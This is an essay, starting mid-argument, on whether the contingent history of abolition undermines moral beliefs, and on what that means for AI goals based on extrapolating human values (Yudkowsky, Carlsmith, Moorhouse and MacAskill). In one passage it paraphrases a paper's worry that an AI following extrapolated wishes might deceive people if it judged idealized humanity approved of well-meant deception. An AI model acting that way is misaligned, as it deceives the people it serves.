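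Klenk argues against an evolutionary version of this view that applies to all moral beliefs. Darwin had suggested that if people were reared like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Klenk replies that if human evolution had gone only slightly differently, people would not disagree with us about every moral question. If it had gone very differently, they might, but they would not be our epistemic peers, meaning people who have equally good evidence and handle it equally well, or who are at least as likely to be right. He assumes that only disagreement with peers should trouble us.

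The first half of Klenk's dilemma does little to reassure us about slavery, because a world that kept slavery need not differ much from ours. Different politics in the 1780s might have been enough. The second half helps more, because if slavery had survived through governments burning pamphlets and silencing slaves, its defenders would have had worse evidence than we do. It would be more worrying if slaves had published freely for two centuries and most other people had still approved of slavery, but nobody has shown that this could easily have happened.

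Even so, the reason for doubt seems to be the unreliable process rather than these imaginary people. Suppose a world government once drew lots to decide whether schools would teach that it is wrong to lie to strangers, and everyone now agrees that it is. Someone who discovers the lottery, and has no other reason for her belief, should be less sure of it. The lottery is enough to explain why, since its result didn't depend on whether such lies are wrong. Mogensen could say that another draw would have produced people who disagree with her. Imagining them is a good way to notice that the process is unreliable, but it adds no further evidence.

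In 1750, planters and millions of other people thought slavery was acceptable, so we don't need to imagine people who hold that view.

### MacAskill on whether abolition had to happen

How easily slavery could have survived is a question for historians. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) because he wants to know whether deliberate efforts to change moral views can make a lasting difference. If slavery was going to end anyway, the abolitionists only made it end sooner.

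MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent. Slaves have resisted throughout history, he notes, so resistance alone can't explain why a successful campaign arose in Britain and in no earlier slave society. He gives part of the credit to a fairly small group of Quakers. One of them, Benjamin Lay, had seen slavery in Barbados and embarrassed slave-owning Quakers with theatrical protests. At a meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, splattering the people near him with what looked like blood.

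Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, explains how much this case draws on Brown's research. Brown emphasizes the historical moment, whereas MacAskill emphasizes the activists' choices. In Brown's account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue and raised questions about how Britain should run its empire. Groups then found that opposing slavery served their other purposes. For example, Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination.

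80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose podcast interviewed Brown, also argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect lasting moral campaigns against slavery to have begun more than once. They began only once, although slavery was basic to many civilizations and people in several of them questioned it.

The fact that abolition arose independently only once is good evidence that it was not bound to happen in ancient Rome or medieval Korea. It is weaker evidence about the nineteenth century, because Britain used its navy and diplomacy to spread abolition before most other countries had a chance to reach it independently. There would be only one independent case even if other countries would later have abolished slavery on their own.

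The main reply to MacAskill is that slavery faced many other pressures, so something else would have ended it without Lay or Clarkson. The oldest version of this reply, Eric Williams's claim that slavery had become unprofitable, has held up poorly. Modern industry doesn't rule out forced labor either, since Nazi Germany made millions of foreigners work in its factories and on its farms. But Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, points to other causes that MacAskill neglects. MacAskill barely discusses the Haitian Revolution, and Schliesser can't recall any mention of the American Civil War. Schliesser also objects that MacAskill exaggerates how universal slavery was, since many cultures didn't practice it.

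Haiti is especially hard to reconcile with the view that abolition depended entirely on British campaigners. Slaves there rebelled in 1791 and by 1793 had forced the French authorities to declare them free, while Britain was sending troops who tried to preserve slavery. But a successful revolt in one colony did not bring about a worldwide ban, and Cuba's planters responded to the collapse of Haiti's sugar production by importing more slaves.

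Brown himself takes a middle position. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that other governments gave up their slave trades largely because of British pressure. Yet he declines to call today's worldwide consensus unlikely or highly contingent. He also doubts that anyone can say much about such alternatives. He thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

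If MacAskill is right that slavery could easily have lasted until now, much of the difference would have been in what people did rather than in what they believed. Brown thinks that unease about slavery was old and common, and that people quieted it with convenient stories, such as that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives. During the American Revolution, colonists blamed British merchants for slavery and Britons blamed American planters, which would have made little sense if neither side had seen anything wrong with it. So a world that had kept slavery might have contained many people who half knew that it was wrong, and their failure to act would be only weak evidence against our view that slavery is wrong.

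### Hanson on cultural drift

MacAskill hopes activists can improve moral views, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks activists are part of the reason to distrust recent moral changes. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that the process that used to keep cultures in working order has broken down.

Hanson starts from the idea that humans owe their success to copying one another. Groups with useful customs grew, and groups with harmful ones shrank or disappeared, so useful customs spread even when nobody understood why they worked. This requires many different cultures, strong pressure on each of them, and customs and circumstances that change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

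Hanson says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. Now elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large changes that have little to do with whether a society will survive. He therefore expects shared norms to drift in harmful directions, except in technology and business, where firms can still try different things and fail. The main symptom he points to is falling birth rates. The Amish, by contrast, double about every twenty years, and at that rate today's 400,000 or so would become about 400 million in two centuries.

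Some of this drift is random. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* describes how random drift can look like progress to people who judge the past by how far its views are from their own. Suppose a society has yes-or-no views on ten moral questions, and each century it changes its mind about one of them, chosen at random. On average, its members will agree with their ancestors from one century ago on 9 questions, from five centuries ago on 6.6, and from ten centuries ago on 5.5. Because agreement increases towards the present, history will seem to them to have been moving towards their views.

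But the changes Huemer lists nearly all go in one direction, and Hanson doesn't think they were random. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a reply to Huemer, he attributes them mostly to wealth. Richer countries are more liberal, countries become more liberal as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in liberal values. He suggests that wealth removes the fear that once turned foragers into farmers, so people return to foragers' habits. If so, the part of the change caused by wealth was not very contingent, since any society that became rich would probably have gone through it.

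Hanson also argues that a steady trend is a bad sign. A rational person who expects to be more confident of something next year should already be more confident now, so her opinions should move unpredictably as evidence comes in. This is correct for ideal reasoners, but people who cling to old opinions and give in a little at a time would show a steady trend even if all the evidence supported the correct view. Huemer's reformers are like this, because they can move only a short distance from the views around them.

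The best objection to the argument about drift is that a custom can help a culture survive without being right. Slavery passed Hanson's test for thousands of years, in cultures that faced plenty of war and famine. If selection never favored correct moral views, its weakening is no reason to think our views have become less accurate. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online essay, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working normally, and the things Hanson says he would miss, such as innovation and liberality, are values of his own culture.

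Hanson replied in the comments that this is his point, and that people who value their culture should want to know that it is in danger, as Romans who loved theirs should have. The danger is a sensible reason to worry about birth rates, but it is not evidence that liberal values are mistaken, just as the fall of Rome was not evidence against Roman law.

### If moral truth depends on our attitudes

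So far, the danger has been that history might have led people away from a moral truth that doesn't depend on what they value. Constructivists deny that there is such a truth. Sharon Street, for example, holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values, together with the non-moral facts. On this view, it is no great coincidence that people's values fit the moral truth, because the truth depends on those values. Contingency also looks harmless, since people with a different history would have had different values, and different moral truths would have applied to them.

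The same explanation seems to work for slaveholders. Smyth points out in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that Street may have to admit that many people were as reliable about morality as we are, even though they thought slavery was just. He calls this result "moral parity". Some realists risk it too, because if the right norms are whichever ones maximize welfare in a society's circumstances, slavery might have been right in some harsh conditions.

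Few philosophers want to accept this, and most constructivists don't have to, because they distinguish the values people have from the values that determine the truth. A constructivist can say the planter was wrong by his own standards. He believed that a person's suffering matters and that nobody should separate a child from its mother. If he had understood what slaves went through and applied his principles consistently, he would have condemned slavery.

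Smyth replies that anyone who says this must offer a "theory of error", which explains why so many others went wrong without applying equally to us. For example, a woman who thinks that a stick in an aquarium is bent, and trusts her eyes, needn't be troubled if one person says it is straight. But if ten thousand people with normal sight say so, she can't keep citing the reliability of human eyesight, because theirs is as good as hers. She needs to point to some other difference between her and them, such as that they saw the stick out of the water.

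Constructivists usually explain slaveholders' views by saying that they had their facts wrong. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that such explanations almost always fail to account for the moral disagreements that matter most. A belief that sounds factual may actually be a moral one. Enlightenment writers, for example, defended the rights of all humans but used "human" more narrowly when discussing race. People also invent facts to defend views they already hold. Someone disgusted by cockroaches may say that they spread disease, but would still want to exterminate them if they didn't. The search for elaborate psychological differences between peoples began only in the eighteenth century, long after the hostility it was supposed to justify.

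Cartwright's disease of runaway slaves fits Smyth's description well. Refuting it would probably not have changed Cartwright's opinion of slavery. But a constructivist claims that the planter's other values gave him reason to change his mind, which could be true even if pride and income would have stopped him. The false belief may have been a rationalization, but his need for one suggests that what he was doing was wrong by some of his own values.

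This answer works less well for a slaveholder like Calhoun, who was willing to give up the principle of equality. Perhaps someone could know all the facts, have perfectly consistent values, and still approve of slavery. Street accepts that such a person is possible and would be making no mistake by his own standards, though she thinks real people are rarely like that. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard try to rule him out by arguing that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If that argument worked, slavery would be wrong for everyone, whatever values history had given them. But many philosophers think that valuing one's own humanity doesn't require valuing other people's.

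A constructivist who ties moral truth to a society's values instead of an individual's has another answer. In 1860 more than half the people of South Carolina were slaves, so the society as a whole did not approve of slavery. Claiming that it did means leaving the slaves out of the society, and few constructivists would want a theory that excludes them. The answer is less useful where slaves were a small minority.

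Finally, a constructivist can judge the planter by her own values and say that slavery was wrong in 1750 whatever he thought. Her values may well commit her to that judgment, since she cares about slaves in any century. But the independence requirement doesn't let her use it to show that she is more reliable than he is. To do that, she would still have to show that his values, properly thought through, lead to her conclusion.

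## What each answer means for extrapolating human values

A constructivist who says the planter was wrong by his own standards is referring to what he would have valued with better information and more time to think. Working this out is called extrapolating his values. The procedure starts from a person's present values, improves the information and reasoning behind them, and takes the resulting values as a guide. People who disagree about whether the origins of values matter will also disagree about what the procedure has to improve.

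### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known version is a proposed goal for AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what programmers should want from an AI far more capable than any human. He distrusted short lists of moral principles because whoever wrote the list might get a principle wrong, and the AI might make that mistake permanent. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

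His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A respects his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. For humanity as a whole, the volition is what people would wish if they:

- knew more;
- thought faster;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had grown up farther together.

The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. If the wishes don't agree on anything, the AI should not force an answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, reserves the goal for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims.

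Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to include moral growth. He writes that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and that something we do now may horrify our descendants in the same way. He hoped an AI could discover this in advance.

However, it would be hard to check the AI's answer by looking at it. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and approve it or stop the AI, but a judge from 1800 might have stopped a future without slavery.

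The rest depends on what the procedure does to people who are badly wrong. One example is a merchant in 1750 in Bristol, one of Britain's main slaving ports, who owns shares in several slave ships and thinks the trade respectable.

### Giving the merchant facts and better reasoning

If origins are irrelevant, it doesn't matter why the merchant approves of the trade. The AI only has to correct his facts and his reasoning.

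That might be enough. Suppose he thinks it wrong to seize innocent people and sell them, but believes that his captains buy only criminals and prisoners taken in just wars. The AI could show him that many captives had been kidnapped, and that raiders attacked villages to get people to sell. It could also correct his belief that the trade is good for English sailors. Defenders called the trade a nursery for seamen, but Clarkson went through ships' muster rolls in the 1780s and found that more than a fifth of the crew members died.

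Once the merchant knows the captives are innocent, he can't keep both his principle and his business. But, like Calhoun, he could give up the principle instead, or narrow it so that it protects only Englishmen. His choice depends on how strongly he holds each belief, which his upbringing in Bristol strongly influenced.

So this design works if the merchant's own premises support abolition more strongly than they support the trade. Some merchants' premises would, but other merchants would end up as better-informed and more consistent slave traders. In those cases the procedure gives the wrong answer, even though someone who thinks origins are irrelevant can rightly say that these men are mistaken, because good reasons against slavery exist whether or not they accept them.

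### Telling him what caused his values

If the origins of a value are evidence about whether it is justified, the AI should also tell the merchant where his values came from, so that he can give less weight to those with unreliable causes.

Yudkowsky's proposal includes something like this. He imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the reason he gave. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

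An AI might find the following in the merchant's mind:

| What he values | Where he got it |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, as an honest business | It made his father rich, and most of his friends are in it. |
| Keeping his word | Merchants who break their word lose their credit. |
| Comforting frightened children | His own son died at five, and he can't bear to hear a child cry. |
| English liberty | He learned to love it from "Rule, Britannia!", a song from 1740, when Britain was at war with Spain. |

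The merchant's approval of the slave trade looks suspect, since money and friends would have led him to approve whether or not it was wrong. But the same objection applies to his honesty, pity and love of liberty. Fear of losing credit, grief and a patriotic song would have influenced him whether or not those values are good. Losing his love of liberty would be especially harmful, because he would then have less reason to condemn his business than before. The song is only about Britons never being slaves, but British abolitionists later appealed to the same pride.

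*The Genetic Fallacy* advises doubting ideas from a suspect source without rejecting them outright, and values from such a source should be treated the same way. It is harder to say how far to discount them. Someone who loses the evidence for a factual belief can return to the probability she gave it before she had that evidence, but values have no obvious equivalent. Indifference isn't a neutral starting point, because a man indifferent to liberty and to crying children has no reason to stop selling people.

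The procedure could also go wrong by relying on the merchant's own view of which causes are bad. This kind of reliance helps in Fred's case, because Fred disapproves of hatred, but the merchant may disapprove of his pity. Suppose he feels sick whenever he boards one of his ships, is ashamed of this, and wishes he were tougher. If the AI makes him more the person he wishes he were, it will remove the feeling most likely to change his mind.

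### Giving him new experiences

If people can learn moral truths through non-rational causes, facts and self-knowledge may not be enough to extrapolate someone's values. The merchant may also need to spend years among former slaves who can answer him back, lose customers to a sugar boycott, or live through something like Anderson's experiments in living.

The clause about having "grown up farther together" allows for this. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict how people would influence one another, not what they would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell. One of his reasons is to include the social forces that make people nicer.

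But people can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. John Newton took command of his first slave ship in 1750 and saw captives suffer every day, yet he had no scruples about the trade at the time. A revolt on board might persuade the merchant that captives want their freedom, or just that he needs stronger chains. Someone has to choose which experiences he gets, and if the designers choose those that turn people into abolitionists, they have decided the answer in advance. Yudkowsky thinks the extrapolation might leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trashy television. A similar choice could leave out the influence of either the planters or the rebels.

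The simulation might also do harm. Yudkowsky discusses the worry that, to predict people, an AI may have to model them in such detail that the models become people. An AI that simulated a slave ship well enough to teach the merchant something might create conscious captives. He also notes that ruling out conscious simulations could bias the results.

Under Yudkowsky's full proposal, other people could also outvote the merchant. It extrapolates the values of all living humans, so in 1750 it would have included the Africans whom his captains might buy. Their wish not to be slaves would have been strong and clear, and it could have blocked the trade even if no merchant changed his mind. But including everyone is a moral decision, and many people in 1750 would have rejected it. Yudkowsky includes only humans and lets them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

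### Where the standard for good causes comes from

All three designs require someone to judge which changes would improve the merchant's thinking. The merchant himself might think that a man of property who reads his Bible calmly is a good judge of right and wrong, and that an angry runaway is a bad one. Most people today put more trust in open debate and the testimony of victims. They learned to do so partly from the history of abolition, in which calm men of property were often wrong.

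Any standard for judging which causes of moral change are good is itself a product of history. If we choose a standard because it would turn a merchant against slavery, we can't then cite his change of mind as evidence that slavery is wrong.

Yudkowsky's essay suggests a partial answer. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake, and he tries to follow that advice himself. Telling them to build in the correct morality would be useless, because they would build in their own. He could ask them to extrapolate everyone's values, and they could ask the same of him. The merchant and an abolitionist could both accept a rule that people should find out the facts, though they might disagree about whose testimony to hear. Rules that opponents would recommend to each other are fairer than rules one side chooses, but there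 may be too few of them to settle the question.

Yudkowsky also denies that anyone could start from an ideal standard. To ask what she would mean by wisdom if she were wiser, a person already needs some idea of what wisdom is. She can begin by asking what she would mean by it if she knew more and had longer to think, and then let that improved self take the next step. The extrapolation has to climb from what he calls "the foothills of your current self", which in the merchant's case is a self living in Bristol in 1750.

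### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith (2021) explains in *On the limits of idealized values* why choosing a procedure is so difficult. The essay examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes toward it after some idealizing procedure. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view but came to doubt that any one procedure has special authority.

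Giving people full information may not be a neutral way to extrapolate their values, because a person with full information would hardly be human. Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. That world probably isn't conscious, and he can explain its appeal only by comparing it to abstract jazz. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear what could settle whether galaxy Joe understands something precious or his values have gone badly wrong.

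Distinguishing insight from manipulation is just as hard. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. One possible test treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and that seems harmless even though it fails the test.

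Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure:

- **By the facts alone.** Facts don't settle how much weight to give intuition against simplicity, or which arguments to hear first.
- **By the person's present attitudes.** She may be torn about how to reflect. This approach also treats her views about reflection as infallible and lets them overrule her other values without explaining why they should.
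- **By her idealized attitudes.** This is circular, like telling a group to choose its voting method by using the best voting method. Requiring only that a procedure approve of itself is too weak, since someone whom a brainwasher has taught to value nothing but paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

The merchant's case shows why self-approval is a poor test of whether someone's values have improved. He would look back on the process as an education whether the AI had turned him into an abolitionist or a more determined slave trader.

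### Replies to Carlsmith

Most of these difficulties would matter less if all reasonable procedures led to the same values. If the merchant would condemn slavery whether he first heard a captive's story or a planter's, nobody would need to decide which he should hear first. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but doesn't think we can assume it.

Another reply is to tolerate some vagueness. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith's possible ideal selves might disagree about a lot, but he expects hardly any of them to want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure it would be a mistake. If nearly every plausible procedure led the merchant to condemn the trade, he would have good reason to reconsider it. This is probably the most useful reply in practice, though people still have to decide which procedures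 are plausible.

A reader's comment on the essay recommends small steps, with the person approving each one before taking the next. The merchant might begin by imagining that he had a secure income from something else. He would probably agree that he could then think more clearly, and he would have one less motive for defending the trade. The commenter admits that the easy steps soon run out and that even these can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

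Carlsmith instead prefers the answer that an ideal self has authority over a person only if she gives it that authority. She can treat her possible selves as advisers, but she has to decide what to value. One of Carlsmith's friends worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, but admits he hasn't fully explained how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

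This may be a good description of what individuals have to do. But it leaves the merchant free to listen to all his advisers and keep selling people. It is also of little help to someone designing an AI, who has to decide how much to trust other people's ideal selves.

### Aiming at truth or at endorsement

Carlsmith's objections are most serious if the extrapolation procedure alone makes its result correct. We can identify an ideal judge of what time it is because there is a right answer to check their judgment against. If moral realism is true, extrapolation is likewise a search for the right answer, and some methods are more reliable than others. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, describes the task under realism as estimation. It adds that realism does not specify what the moral facts are or how to infer them from people's behavior. If people instead construct moral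 truths by reasoning, the task is to give the AI the right way of reasoning.

Yudkowsky's proposal aims at what people would endorse. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim for, calls the proposal "volitional all the way down" because the test of a correct answer is still what humanity would want.

If the procedure aims at truth, the merchant's approval has less support because it came from his father's profits, whether or not he minds. If the procedure aims at endorsement, this origin matters only if he would mind after thinking it over. He might even find it reassuring if he believed that God rewards honest trades with profit.

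*Position* argues for limits on what extrapolated wishes can justify. An AI that followed those wishes would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of well-meant deception. The paper therefore proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it says almost any set of goals needs. Such a minimum is worth having, but it would barely constrain the merchant, who could run a slaving business competently, keep honest accounts and honor his contracts.

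*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) takes a middle course. It suggests judging whether a change of values is an improvement from the point of view of the person or community that holds them, for example by asking whether the new values are more coherent or fit the facts better. This avoids imposing an outsider's morality, but the answer may depend on whether the community is Bristol's merchants or everyone their trade affects.

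We could not tell from agreement which kind of procedure we had. The online essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist could both expect everyone to reach the same ideals after reflection and still disagree about whether those ideals were true.

### Telling moral change from noise

Whatever its aim, extrapolation has to start from people's present values, and people's answers about these are not steady. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes.

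The researchers recruited 1,410 people and analyzed the answers of the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions and passed all the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that participants would not recognize them.

Participants changed their answers to these repeated comparisons between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Someone who flipped a coin each time would depart from her more common answer a little over a third of the time, so participants' answers were far from random, though not close to consistent either. People who took longer over their answers were slightly less consistent, so carelessness doesn't explain all the changes.

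Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the answers. They compared two groups, 153 people who were less stable both in their answers and in how they weighed the patients' features, and 147 who were more stable in both. The error rate was higher for the less stable group, by about 16 percentage points for models each trained on one person's answers and by 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's. In three of four tests, predictions for the less stable group also got worse over time.

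The researchers wanted AI to follow "legitimate" changes of mind and ignore arbitrary ones, but participants' answers alone did not show which were which. For example, many participants based their choices on fewer features as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired. An AI should follow their later choices in the first case and perhaps their earlier ones in the second.

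So even if a procedure aims only at endorsement, its designers need to know what causes people to change their minds. The study lasted two weeks at most and used imaginary patients, so it can't show how often deeper convictions change. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That should help, though if asked why he wanted to kill Steve, Fred would have given a good reason that wasn't his real one.

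### Whether reflection would lead people to agree

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most people would probably not arrive at the same values, even under good conditions and with AI advisers far more intelligent than themselves. They think past moral progress is weak evidence for future agreement, partly because we are products of the process we are judging.

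Present agreement isn't strong evidence of future agreement either. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these help with almost any aim, and people may disagree more about what to do once they have plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that we have done very little reflecting so far. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten meters, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If every step were random, they would typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps each, and about 141 apart after 10,000.

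This comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in the same direction, but facts about suffering might, at least for people who already care about it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that neither realism nor anti-realism makes full agreement likely. If realism is true, the correct morality may be so strange that people who discover it won't want to follow it. If realism is false, people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. Even two people who both want to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best.

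However, they are asking for enough agreement to achieve most of what is valuable in the distant future, and condemning slavery requires much less. People who disagree about the best possible experience can still agree that nobody should own anyone else. Yudkowsky's proposal also requires less agreement to forbid something than to promote it.

AI systems could also do some of the reflecting, but the result may depend on which system does it and how. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested a wide range of models with a survey based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the rules of a debate between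 models influenced their moral verdicts. When two models agreed on who was to blame, the values they cited were also more alike. If the format helped produce that agreement, the agreement is no better evidence than that of Sherif's groups about the spot of light.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) considers using language models to look for reflective equilibrium and warns that they may appear to reconcile views that still conflict. They may also settle on safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. For instance, an AI might report that the merchant and his captives all value dignity and fair dealing, without mentioning whether he may sell them.
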